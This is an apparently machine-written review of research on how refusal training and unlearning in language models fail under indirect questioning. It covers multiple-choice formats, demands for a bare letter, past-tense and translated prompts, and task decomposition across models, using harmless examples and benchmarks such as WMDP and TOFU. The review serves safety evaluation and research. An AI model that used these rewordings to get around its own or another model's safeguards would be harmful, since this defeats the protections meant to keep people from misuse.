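# How refused or unlearned knowledge resurfaces when a language model is asked indirectly

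## What it means for a model to refuse, to unlearn and to be asked indirectly

A large language model generates text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picking one, and repeating. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text, some of which covers subjects they do not want the model to explain, such as weapons or breaking into computer networks. Once a model has been trained on this text, they have two main remedies. *Refusal training* makes the model decline harmful requests, without aiming to delete the underlying knowledge. *Unlearning* changes the model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge.

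Refusal training and unlearning can each hold up against one way of asking and fail against another. A *direct request* is a plain question or instruction that openly asks for the knowledge. An *indirect format* is any other way of asking for it, such as multiple choice, another language or tense, fiction, code or subtasks. A *leak* is an answer to an indirect format that reveals knowledge the safeguard's standard test did not bring out. How to interpret a leak depends on what refusal training and unlearning do to a model.

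### How pretraining stores a fact

In pretraining, the model predicts each next token of a text, and a loss function scores the prediction. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6 and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1. After each batch of text, an optimiser slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, to lower the loss. This process repeats over trillions of tokens.

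If the training corpus often mentions that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, the weights come to favour "Ulaanbaatar" after many different lead-ins. The same weights also take part in many unrelated predictions, and there is no single record of the fact to delete. Researchers do have some idea of where such knowledge sits. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) directs its unlearning method at the network's MLP layers (blocks that process each position in the text separately) on the grounds that these encode knowledge. Saying that a model "knows" a fact is shorthand for saying that some reasonable input elicits it more often than chance.

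### What refusal training rewards

Refusal training comes after pretraining and trains the model to favour replies that refuse harmful requests. In the most common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several replies to a prompt, people (or a second model trained on people's choices) score them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Direct preference optimisation is a simpler method that uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

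The score depends only on the text of the reply. A good refusal earns the same reward whether the weights hold a full answer or none, so the training creates no pressure to weaken the knowledge itself. Tests of refusal also score only the reply. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early test set of 939 risky questions, accepts three kinds of reply as safe: declining, disputing the question's premise, and giving general advice with suitable disclaimers. A model that didn't know the answers would therefore get full marks if it politely declined.

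After refusal training, a model must also still answer harmless requests. Refusing them because they resemble harmful ones is called *over-refusal*, and developers who increase refusals without checking for it can end up with a safe product that people don't want to use.

### What unlearning changes

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical aim of unlearning as a model that behaves as if it had been retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Because retraining a large model is rarely feasible, the survey adopts the working goal that the model should no longer memorise the content of the *forget set* (the facts or texts to remove) but should keep everything else. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) defines unlearning as the model losing access to the information, and adds that a good method makes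 this loss permanent, so that neither fine-tuning nor any other strategy brings the information back. A method can do well on the working goal, as measured by a fixed set of questions, without making the loss permanent.

The bluntest unlearning method is gradient ascent. For each question and answer in the forget set, it adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the answer, whereas ordinary training lowers it. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The optimiser can therefore keep raising the loss, and doing so damages weights that other knowledge depends on. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) also describes a variant, gradient difference, that adds the ordinary loss on a *retain set* of material the model should keep.

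*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a repair, usually shortened to NPO. It borrows from direct preference optimisation but treats each forget-set answer as a rejected reply with no preferred partner. Let r be the probability the model now gives that answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning began. NPO minimises

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

averaged over the forget set, where β is a positive setting. This loss can never fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits the lower bound with preventing collapse. The gradient shows how. Each example receives the gradient-ascent push multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and the multiplier is 1, so NPO begins as plain gradient ascent. With β set to 1, the multiplier is about 0.18 once the answer has dropped to a tenth of its old probability, and about 0.02 at a hundredth. *Extracting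 Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) accordingly describes NPO as a stabilised form of gradient ascent.

Gradient ascent and NPO both lower the probability of particular strings of text. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, instead changes the model's activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text.

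1. Draw a random direction u once, and fix a scaling factor c.
2. Feed the model hazardous text and penalise the squared distance between its activations at one chosen layer and c·u. This drags the activations toward a large, meaningless vector that later layers have trouble processing.
3. Feed it harmless text (Wikipedia articles) and penalise any departure from the original model's activations at the same layer.
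4. Add the two penalties, with a weight on the second, and update only the chosen layer and the two before it.

The hazardous text consists of biology papers and passages on offensive hacking from GitHub. RMU never trains on the test questions, because its designers wanted it to remove knowledge of a whole field using limited samples.

Another method in Maini and colleagues' comparison trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "I do not know the answer" or one of about a hundred variants. Although this method is called unlearning, it trains the model to use particular wording, much as refusal training does.

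### Three states behind the same silence

Suppose a model does not answer when asked where a certain person was born. Its training data may have contained no text about that person, or unlearning may have destroyed whatever in its weights produced the answer. The model may also still have the information but not output it. An outsider cannot tell which of these is true from a single unanswered question.

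In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 matched sets of prompts to compare refusals from ignorance with refusals from safety policy. They report that the two partly share an internal mechanism, so the resemblance is not only in wording. Examining a model's internals therefore does not automatically show whether it refused from ignorance or from policy.

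Maini and colleagues raise the same difficulty for unlearning. If a model always abstains when asked about someone, it is hard to know whether the information is gone. Researchers can compare the model with one that never saw the data. They can also train a *probe*, a simple predictor that reads a piece of information from the model's internal activations. Li and colleagues did this because an unlearned model might "still retain hazardous knowledge, but refuse to answer". Another option is to ask the model in a different format, which needs no access to the weights.

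In these checks, a run of correct answers, beyond what luck and hints in the questions explain, is strong evidence against both kinds of ignorance. Continued silence is much weaker evidence for ignorance, since the next format might succeed. Some models fall between the states. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU, which alters three layers, may obfuscate knowledge more than it removes it. If traces of a fact survive in the weights but later layers cannot use them, "no longer knows" and "knows and does not say" are both partly accurate.

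### WMDP, TOFU and JailbreakBench

Much of the evidence on leaks comes from three test sets, and each builds in its own idea of a normal question.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues released alongside RMU. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the writers asked about knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the dangerous kind. The scoring software counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates highest as its answer, so the model cannot abstain, and guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues hold that a low scorer likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, while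 a high scorer may still be unable to put the pieces together. The first half of that claim assumes that a model that fails to pick the right letters lacks the knowledge, and a leak would call that assumption into question. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) still measures unlearning by accuracy on WMDP questions.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, uses fictional authors instead of real hazards. Maini and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with details such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions, and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. These authors don't appear in pretraining data, so researchers first fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. *ICCU* (2026) points out that WMDP doesn't need this first step because ordinary pretraining data already covers much of its content.

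Because the authors in TOFU are fictional, it allows a true reference model, which WMDP cannot offer. This is a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned only on the other authors, so it never knew the forgotten ones. TOFU's main measure of forgetting compares the unlearned model with this reference model. For each forget-set question, it divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a reworded true answer, then runs a statistical test on whether these ratios have the same distribution in both models. The rewording is meant to catch models that have lost the exact trained sentence but kept the fact. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

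*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tests refusal with 100 direct harmful requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. A little over half of the requests are newly written. Each is paired with a harmless request on the same topic to check for over-refusal. For instance, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a question about businesses that have misused donations. A *judge* is the model, rule or person that decides whether a reply counts as harmful or correct. It receives the reply together with the original goal, and an attack succeeds if some prompt yields a reply that the judge accepts as meeting that goal. Since the goal stays fixed while the prompt may vary, the same 100 requests can test both direct asking and any rewording.

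Benchmarks differ in their standard test, and so in what counts as asking indirectly. For a model with refusal training, the standard test is an open request like those in JailbreakBench, and multiple choice is indirect. For a model unlearned on WMDP, the standard test is multiple choice, and an open question is indirect, even though it is what a user would most naturally type. TOFU's standard test consists of open questions worded as in training, so multiple choice, translations and chained questions are all indirect. A multiple-choice result may therefore be evidence of a leak in one study and the standard measure of whether the safeguard worked in another.

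### One birthplace, six ways of asking

A harmless example in the style of TOFU shows what the formats change. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on facts about Mirela Oostkamp, a novelist who does not exist, and one of the facts is that she was born in Trieste. They then unlearn her, or train the model to decline questions about her. The same fact can come up in any of these forms:

| Format | What the user asks for | Reply that carries the fact |
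| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request | Her place of birth | Trieste |
| Options | Her birthplace, out of Bergen, Trieste, Porto and Graz | The second option |
| Another language | Her place of birth, asked in Italian | Trieste |
| Story | A scene in which a radio host introduces her and mentions her home town | A host who mentions Trieste |
| Code lookup | The blank entry in a program's table of authors and birthplaces | "Trieste" in the blank |
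| Two linked questions | The castle on the coast just outside the city where she was born | Miramare |

The multiple-choice options include the answer, so the model only has to recognise it. A model that had never heard of Oostkamp would still be right one time in four, so a single correct choice is weak evidence of knowledge, but a high score over hundreds of such questions is strong evidence. The Italian version keeps the question but changes nearly every token, which tests whether the safeguard depends on English wording. In a story the model is free to invent, so a made-up town doesn't show whether it knows the answer, but it would be unlikely to write "Trieste" by chance. In the code lookup, the model fills in a gap instead of answering a question, a format that may look quite unlike the examples in the forget set or the refusal training.

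Answers to linked questions are the hardest to interpret. The model must get from Oostkamp to Trieste and from Trieste to Miramare, and the name Trieste need not appear anywhere. A correct answer depends on the supposedly missing fact, but the model could also answer wrongly just because it does not know the castle, so a careful tester also asks which castle stands outside Trieste.

### Attack success rate and retained share

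Studies of refusal mostly report an *attack success rate*, which is the share of harmful requests for which the judge decides that at least one reply gives the harmful help asked for. For example, a tester might put 100 harmful requests to a model in five rewordings each, which makes 500 replies. If the judge marks 60 replies as harmful, that is 12% of the replies. But if those 60 replies belong to 37 different requests, the attack success rate is 37%.

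Because only one try has to work, more tries can raise the figure. If a rewording works 5% of the time and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of twenty tries works is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Two rates are comparable only if the testers allowed the same number of tries and used the same judge.

Studies of unlearning usually report accuracy, which needs a correction for guessing. The *retained share* is accuracy after unlearning minus chance, divided by accuracy before unlearning minus chance. If a model scores 65% on four-option questions before unlearning and 35% afterwards, its retained share is (35 − 25)/(65 − 25), or 25%. Suppose the original model is weaker in another language, and scores 45% on translated questions before unlearning and 37% afterwards. The retained share in translation is (37 − 25)/(45 − 25), or 60%, so unlearning removed far less of what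 the model could show in that language, even though the two final scores are nearly the same. The calculation only works if the scores before and after unlearning come from the same format.

For open questions, chance is close to zero, so the retained share reduces to the ratio of the two accuracies. The share can also be negative, when accuracy falls below chance. Doshi and Stickland let the model decline and count a non-answer as wrong, which can pull accuracy well below 25%, so they also report accuracy on only the questions the model answered.

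## Four views of what an indirect answer shows

Suppose a model has unlearned facts about Mirela Oostkamp, who was born in Trieste. It gives a useless reply when asked where she was born, but it picks Trieste when given four options, and it does as well on a few hundred similar questions. Researchers can accept all of these results and still interpret them differently.

On the *suppression view*, the model still has the knowledge, and the safeguard only keeps it from coming out directly. On the *artefact view*, the test itself may have produced the score. On the *coverage view*, the safeguard's training left out multiple-choice questions, and better training would close the gap. On the *assembly view*, the thing to judge is what a user can put together from many answers, rather than any single answer. Several papers support more than one view.

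### Suppression: the knowledge is still there

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, hold this view about refusal. They conclude that the training that teaches models to refuse does not remove harmful information and may "merely suppress its direct expression". Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, come to much the same conclusion about unlearning. Their shared argument runs like this:

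1. The model had the knowledge before anyone applied the safeguard.
2. The safeguard works on outputs. Refusal training rewards refusals, and the common unlearning losses lower the probability of each token in a forget-set text.
3. Afterwards, some input or measurement that does not contain the answer still recovers it.
4. Since the answer did not come from the input or the measurement, it came from the model.
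5. So the knowledge outlasted the safeguard, which blocked only its direct expression.

For refusal training, premises 1 and 2 are hardly controversial, because the reward depends only on the reply. Shrivastava and Holtzman support premise 3 with probes, which can often predict what a model would say if a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals) made it answer. But their questions are about things like the average IQ of people in an occupation, and they don't claim that any of the answers are true. Refusal training may therefore leave a stable association in place rather than a fact. Shrivastava and Holtzman also find that the probes sometimes agree with the model's choices between two occupations or countries, though the model usually refused those questions too and needed a jailbreak to answer.

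For unlearning, the same conclusion would mean that the method failed, since the point was to remove the knowledge. Hu and colleagues suggest that the knowledge survives because the usual losses make each token of a text less likely given the tokens before it, but do not remove the associations between one part of the text and another. If something restores the first part, the rest may follow.

They illustrate this with lists of common first names. They fine-tuned a model on lists in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the lists until the model no longer produced the pair. When they retrained it on passages that stopped at "Anthony", the model started writing "Mark" again, although that name appeared nowhere in the retraining text. The model recovered the pair more readily the more often it had occurred in the original lists, and did not recover it when it had occurred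 only once.

Hu and colleagues retrained the model, however, which changes its weights, while an ordinary user asking an indirect question can only type. They suggest that related material placed in a prompt might have a similar effect, but did not test this. Their experiments are good evidence that something survives unlearning, but much weaker evidence that a user could reach it by rewording a question. They also found that keywords became harder to recover as unlearning went further, so "intact" is probably too strong a word for what remains after heavy unlearning.

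### Artefact: the test may have supplied the answer

The weak point in the suppression argument is premise 4, and Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, attack it directly:

1. A correct answer shows that a model kept a fact only to the extent that a model without the fact would have failed the same test.
2. Tests for leaks often add information. An optimised prompt can carry hints about the answers, and retraining on supposedly unrelated material can teach patterns that the forget set shares.
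3. The result also depends on how the tester scores it. A model may favour the right letter and still fail to produce the answer in words.
4. Many reported leaks rest on tests with these faults.
5. So those reports do not settle whether the knowledge survived.

Premise 1 can be written in terms of odds, the probability that the model kept the fact divided by the probability that it lost it:

odds after a correct answer = odds before × P(correct | kept) / P(correct | lost)

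The question about Oostkamp's birthplace offers Bergen, Trieste, Porto and Graz. If a model that kept the fact always picks Trieste and a model that lost it guesses at random, the last fraction is 1 divided by 1/4, so a correct answer multiplies the odds by 4. If the question also mentioned that she grew up in Italy, a model never trained on facts about her would pick Trieste too. The fraction would then fall to 1, and a correct answer would be no evidence that the model kept the fact. Asking hundreds of questions doesn't help if they all contain such hints.

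Feng and colleagues call the tests inconclusive, but they don't claim that the leaks are false. They argue that current tests can understate or overstate the success of unlearning. They accept that a model has not truly unlearned something if it can still generate it in another format, and they recommend that testers report leakage separately for each format. They would therefore take a leak seriously if it appeared in a well-controlled test.

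The artefact view applies less to refusal training, because nobody doubts that the model had the knowledge to begin with. The main doubt is about the judge, which may count a vague or useless reply as harmful help.

Supporters of the suppression view can answer with tests whose prompts add as little information as possible. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that unlearned facts can be recovered "without introducing additional knowledge", and that chained questions often recover them more easily than single questions. But a chain can still contain hints, so the best check is to put the same questions to a model that never had the knowledge, such as TOFU's reference model. For WMDP, that model would have to be pretrained on data without the hazardous material, which is far more expensive.

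### Coverage: the training missed a format

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, start from the examples that an unlearning method trains on. They use the term "form-dependent bias" for unlearning that works in the trained format and fails in others. A similar argument for refusal training is one reading of Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*. Put together, the case is:

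1. A safeguard trains on a limited number of examples in a limited number of formats.
2. What the model learns from them carries over to a new format only if it represents the two formats in a similar way.
3. Leaks appear in formats that the training left out, and they shrink or disappear once the training covers those formats.
4. So a leak marks a gap in the training, and training on more formats, or on the meaning that all formats share, can close it.

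Ye and colleagues describe two kinds of gap, one between tasks and one between tokens. In the first, a method that trains on questions and answers may work on new questions but fail on fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same facts. In the second, unlearning Oostkamp may make the word "Trieste" unlikely, but in a multiple-choice question the right answer is the letter B, which training on the forget set did not target. Asking the model to spell out the answer one character at a time can expose the same gap, because the model must then produce different tokens.

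Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied harmful requests reworded as questions about the past. They think models answer these mainly because they differ from the examples used in refusal training. They report that adding past-tense examples fixes the problem, though it can also make models refuse more harmless requests. They expect refusals to carry over between languages, because models tend to represent different languages similarly, but not between tenses, which need distinct representations. This explanation is a hypothesis that their experiments do not test directly.

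They also mention the possibility that the model treats historical questions as more harmless than questions about the present or future. In that case the problem would be a learned rule, and often a sensible one, since most questions about how people did things in the past are harmless. Training on refusals of past-tense questions might still stop the harmful answers, but it would also push the model towards refusing ordinary history questions.

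Supporters of the coverage view differ on the remedy. Adding formats one at a time is simple, but Ye and colleagues point out that the possible formats are endless. They propose instead to change how the model represents the subject, by editing the weights of one layer so that the name "Stephen King", for example, activates the model's representation of Donald Trump. When asked when King was born, the model then draws on its information about Trump.

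The method should work in any format that names King. But it redirects the name and has no step that erases the facts about him, so a question that describes King without naming him might still elicit those facts. A supporter of the suppression view would call the method a better form of suppression.

### Assembly: one answer is the wrong unit

Suppose a model refuses to give Oostkamp's birthplace, whatever language or format the user asks in. The user asks which castle she could see from her childhood home, and the model says Miramare. In a separate conversation, the user asks which city Miramare stands outside, and the model answers. The model never says where she was born, so neither reply counts as a leak, but the user can now make a good guess.

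This is a harmless case of *decomposition*, which means splitting a task that a model would refuse into subtasks that each look harmless and then combining the answers. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, and Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, both argue that it undermines tests that score replies one at a time:

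1. People who misuse models want a result, such as an answer or a working program. They don't need any particular forbidden reply.
2. They can often get that result from parts that also have legitimate uses.
3. A model can refuse every forbidden request and still supply those parts.
4. So the right question is how much more a user can do with all of the model's answers than without them.

Glukhov and colleagues mainly study how a questioner can extract information by asking a model a series of subquestions and inferring the refused answer from the replies. Jones and colleagues instead study how a user can divide work between models. The user gives the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a capable model that refuses misuse, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that refuses less. The capable model may never state anything hazardous, so making it unlearn hazardous facts would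 not necessarily prevent the misuse.

Premise 4 compares what a user can do with and without the model because libraries and search engines also supply useful parts, and nobody calls them failed safeguards. Glukhov and colleagues measure how much the questioner's confidence in the right answer rises from its starting level. Jones and colleagues point out that someone who could do the whole task alone gains nothing from combining models, so the argument applies only to users with limited skill or time, or to tasks beyond human ability.

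Glukhov and colleagues prove, within their theoretical model, that safeguards limiting what a user can infer also make the language model less useful to honest users. A developer who accepts the assembly view therefore has to decide how much help is too much, rather than simply aim for zero harmful replies.

### Where the views agree and where they conflict

The suppression and coverage views can both be true of current models, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives evidence that fits both. When the researchers gave an unlearned model the sentence template of an answer and had it fill in only the keyword, it leaked the keyword more often than when it answered normally. They conclude that unlearning mainly suppresses templates and leaves knowledge of the keywords largely intact. The surviving knowledge fits the suppression view, and the fact that training wrongly focused on the template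 instead of the keyword fits the coverage view.

If the knowledge is still in the weights after broader training, supporters of the suppression view expect some other method to recover it. Supporters of the coverage view expect good enough training to keep it from resurfacing even in formats the training did not include. A fair experiment would train on several formats, hold others back for testing, and then try to recover the knowledge by retraining on texts that lack the answers.

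Both sides could be right. A model might not reveal the knowledge in any format a user can type, but still reveal it after a little retraining. That may be acceptable if people can only reach the model through a company's website, but not if anyone can download its weights and retrain it.

The artefact view and the suppression view conflict over particular leaks, and a suitable control can settle many of these disputes. The artefact view also raises a problem for the coverage view. If a leak disappears after training on multiple-choice questions, the model may have lost access to the fact, or it may only have learned to avoid the right letter. A test that scores only letters can't show which happened.

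The assembly view is compatible with all three accounts of why a single answer leaks, but it implies that fixing such leaks would not be enough. A user could still combine permitted answers to work out a fact even if coverage were perfect, or if the fact were completely removed but related facts remained. For example, a model with no trace of Oostkamp's birthplace could still reveal it by naming the castle near her childhood home.

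Claims about assembly need controls as well, because the person or model that splits up the task may contribute most of the result. Jones and colleagues allow for this by also testing single models that both split the task and do every part.

The views predict different results when a test is changed in the same way. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) reports that when answer options are added, models retrieve knowledge without triggering refusal. On this account, such scores measure knowledge and provide little information about the safeguard.

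Results across languages can also support more than one view. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) finds signs that unlearning suppresses knowledge in a representation space that languages share. If so, the knowledge would remain recoverable even in languages where the model no longer shows it. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) finds that unlearning transfers unevenly across 174 languages and proposes "coverage-aware" unlearning in response.

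| Change to the test | Suppression | Artefact | Coverage | Assembly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Options added | The model chooses well above chance, even with hints removed | Much of the gain disappears with hint-free options, or when testers score the answer's words instead of its letter | The model leaks if training left out options and their letters | One correct choice matters only if it adds to what the user can work out |
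| Language changed | The knowledge stays recoverable in any language the model handles well, even where it gives no answer | Some differences reflect translation errors or weaker language skills, and shrink when testers compare scores before and after in the same language | Leaks are worst in languages that the model represents least like the training language | Another language is one more source of useful parts |
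| Format included in training | That format stops leaking, but other formats, probes or retraining still recover the knowledge | The score improves, perhaps only because the model has learned how the test works | The leak closes, and training on meaning also closes it in formats left out of training | Users can still combine permitted answers almost as well as before |
| Task split up | Linked questions that depend on the hidden fact still get correct answers | Part of the success comes from hints in the subquestions or from the questioner's own knowledge | Success falls if training covers split tasks, but over-refusal rises | The user succeeds even if the model refuses every direct and reworded request |

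## Whether choosing or ranking options reveals what a model refuses to state

A model that refuses an open question may still pick the right answer from a list, because refusal training does not aim to delete knowledge. It is harder to explain why the refusal disappears and how much of the answer comes from the model rather than the list. A related question is whether comparisons between items can reveal a figure that the model refuses to give.

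### The same questions with and without options

Epifantsev and colleagues asked two small open-weight chat models, Llama-3.1-8B (Meta, 2024) and Qwen3-8B (Alibaba, 2025), every WMDP question in two versions. In one version, they kept the four options and told the model to reply with only a letter. In the other, they removed the options and reworded the 830 questions that made no sense without them, for example by changing "Which of the following genes" to "What genes".

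The researchers asked Llama each open question ten times and Qwen eight times, and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". For questions with answer options, they looked only at the most probable next token and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal.

Llama refused some of the open questions most of the time, but almost never refused them when given answer options. It chose correctly about as often on the questions it had mostly refused as on those it had never refused, and the number of refusals had no statistically significant correlation with correctness. The multiple-choice results therefore could not predict which questions the model would refuse.

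Refusals were fairly rare even in the open version. Llama refused in 3,713 of 36,680 pooled replies (10%), and Qwen in 375 of 29,344 (1.3%), partly because WMDP leaves out the most dangerous knowledge. With so few refusals, the more detailed analyses use small groups of questions. Llama's group has 154 questions that it mostly refused but got right with options, and Qwen's has 40 that it refused at least once but got right.

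### Reading the answer layer by layer

To find out why refusals disappear, Epifantsev and colleagues looked inside the models in three ways. One was a tuned lens, a tool that estimates what a model would output if it stopped partway through its layers:

1. Take the activations at the last position of the prompt, at one layer.
2. Apply a simple linear map, trained so that the resulting predictions match the model's real final predictions as closely as possible.
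3. Convert the result into token probabilities, using the model's own last step.
4. Do this at every layer, and note the probability of the correct letter and of a token that usually opens a refusal.

Llama's refusal token is "I", which opened 99.5% of its refusals and only 1.7% of its other replies. Qwen's refusal tokens are "I" and "As" (as in "As a language model"), which opened 94.4% of its refusals and 0.8% of its other replies.

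On open questions, the probability of the refusal token rose gradually, from about layer 11 to layer 25 in Llama and from layer 16 to layer 35 in Qwen. When the question came with answer options, the probability of the correct letter jumped within a few layers (15 to 18 in Llama, 22 to 25 in Qwen), and the probability of the refusal token stayed near zero throughout. The curves looked the same whether or not the model had refused the open version.

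This result calls for caution because the researchers trained separate lenses for the two formats, and the multiple-choice lens had almost no refusals in its training data. It might therefore miss a refusal that begins to form in the middle layers and then fades.

### Distance from the refusal direction

The next method uses a discovery by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, they found a single direction in the activations that controls refusal. Erasing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The *refusal direction* at a given layer is a difference between two averages:

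r = average activation on refused prompts − average activation on answered prompts

Epifantsev and colleagues computed r from a separate public collection of safety prompts, then measured the cosine between r and the model's activations on each WMDP question. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

At layer 11 of Llama, WMDP questions that the model mostly refused had a cosine of about 0.11 to 0.12 when asked openly and 0.035 to 0.038 when asked with answer options. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03, so the multiple-choice versions looked almost harmless by this measure. Plainly harmful prompts scored about 0.34, so even the open questions produced a fairly weak refusal signal. In Qwen, all the values were close to zero, and the researchers treat that result as only suggestive.

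Removing the refusal direction while the model was choosing among options barely changed the probabilities it assigned to the option letters. The direction therefore seems to carry a signal about refusing rather than the answer.

A low cosine with a refusal direction computed from safety prompts alone doesn't rule out every kind of refusal, because that direction could miss some of what makes a model decline. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals of incomplete requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them raised refusals in much the same way, but with the safety direction erased, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the non-safety requests.

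A model may also register harm when its refusal signal is weak. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds a direction for harmfulness that differs from the one for refusal, and pushing activations along the two can produce opposite behaviour. *Minionese* (2026) draws the implication that a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal.

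The same could be true of multiple choice. The model might represent a WMDP question with options as an ordinary exam question, or it might represent the question as harmful and choose a letter anyway. Epifantsev and colleagues measured the refusal direction but not the harmfulness direction, so their results fit either explanation. The difference matters because a developer monitoring the model's activations could detect the harm only if the model represents it.

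Evidence from other models suggests that refusal is a fairly narrow mechanism added on top of what a model already represents. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) erased the refusal direction from OLMo-3. The model's refusal rate fell from 0.25 to zero, while its score on moral judgements changed by only 0.02. Refusal in OLMo-3 depended mainly on a narrow signal of harm, whereas in Llama it depended on a wider range of moral content. An explanation that works for one model family may therefore not work for another, as the weak Qwen results also suggest.

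### Switching off the heads that write the letter

Token probabilities and cosines only measure what happens alongside a choice, so they do not show that choosing a letter prevents a refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues tested whether it does by interfering with the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one.

They measured how strongly each head's output directly raised the scores of the four letters, averaged over questions the model had answered correctly, and picked the ten heads with the largest effect. On a different set of questions, they replaced those heads' outputs with either zero or their average output on open questions. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

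On questions that Llama mostly refused when asked openly, this lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the probability of the refusal token from 0.007 or 0.008 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads changed little.

This is some evidence that the two compete, but it is weaker than the "direct evidence" the abstract claims. After the change, the refusal token still had only a 5% chance. Token probabilities must sum to 1, so taking 0.12 from the correct letter must raise the probability of other tokens. The random heads are a poor control for this because they hardly lowered the letter's probability. The ten heads are also in layers 24 to 31, well after the point where the tuned lens indicates that Llama's answer has settled, so the experiment tests the final output of the letter more than the earlier choice.

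The refusal token did not return in Qwen when the researchers switched off the heads. They report that it also did not return under a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) that requires a letter. The causal result therefore holds for one small model, and only under some prompts.

### The demand for a bare letter

A simpler experiment gave a much larger effect. Epifantsev and colleagues kept the question and its four options the same and varied only the instructions. With no instructions, the probability of Llama's refusal token was about 0.5. A sentence saying that the question was multiple choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52. When they added an instruction to answer with only a letter, the refusal probability fell to about 0.05, and the probability of the correct letter rose to about 0.75.

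The result was much the same across three wordings of the instruction to choose a letter, and whether it appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. Qwen also chose a letter only when told to. So offering options was not enough to stop Llama from refusing. Most of the effect came from the instruction, which WMDP-style tests add to make scoring easier.

A model may answer only because it was told to output one letter, which prevents it from starting a refusal with "I". A tester can distinguish obedience to the format from a real loss of refusal by giving the model a way to decline within the format.

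### When every option is harmful

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, tried this with more dangerous questions. WMDP questions have one correct answer and are mostly about background knowledge. Chen and colleagues wrote 300 questions about how to do something harmful, such as committing fraud or invading someone's privacy, and gave each one four options, all harmful. They wrote the questions in Chinese and translated them into English, and native speakers checked the result.

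They tested 14 models, one of them both with and without its reasoning mode, in seven formats. The first is a plain question. The others add, in order, options, a label saying that the question is multiple choice, a request to choose, a request to explain the choice, a request for the procedure, and a request for a better method if the model has one.

The language model GPT-4o judged the replies. The researchers report the attack success rate and a stricter "severe" rate, for replies that contain concrete harmful reasoning or practical detail. In English, the average severe rate rose from 5.0% for the plain question to 51.7% when a model had to choose and explain. In Chinese, it rose from 4.7% to 53.4%.

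The intermediate steps help explain the rise. Averaged across models, the severe rate in English was 10.0% when the prompt merely listed the options and 33.4% when it asked the model to choose. As in the Llama experiment, listing options had much less effect than demanding a choice. But for Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, listing the options alone raised the severe rate from 4.7% to 48.7%.

The last step, from 33.4% to 51.7%, is harder to interpret because the judge was instructed to count a reply as severe if it gives logical reasons for a harmful option. A prompt that asks for reasons will therefore produce more severe replies even if the model is no more likely to help. When the prompt also asked for a procedure, many models went back to refusing. Llama's attack success rate in Chinese, for example, fell from 78.0% to 6.0%.

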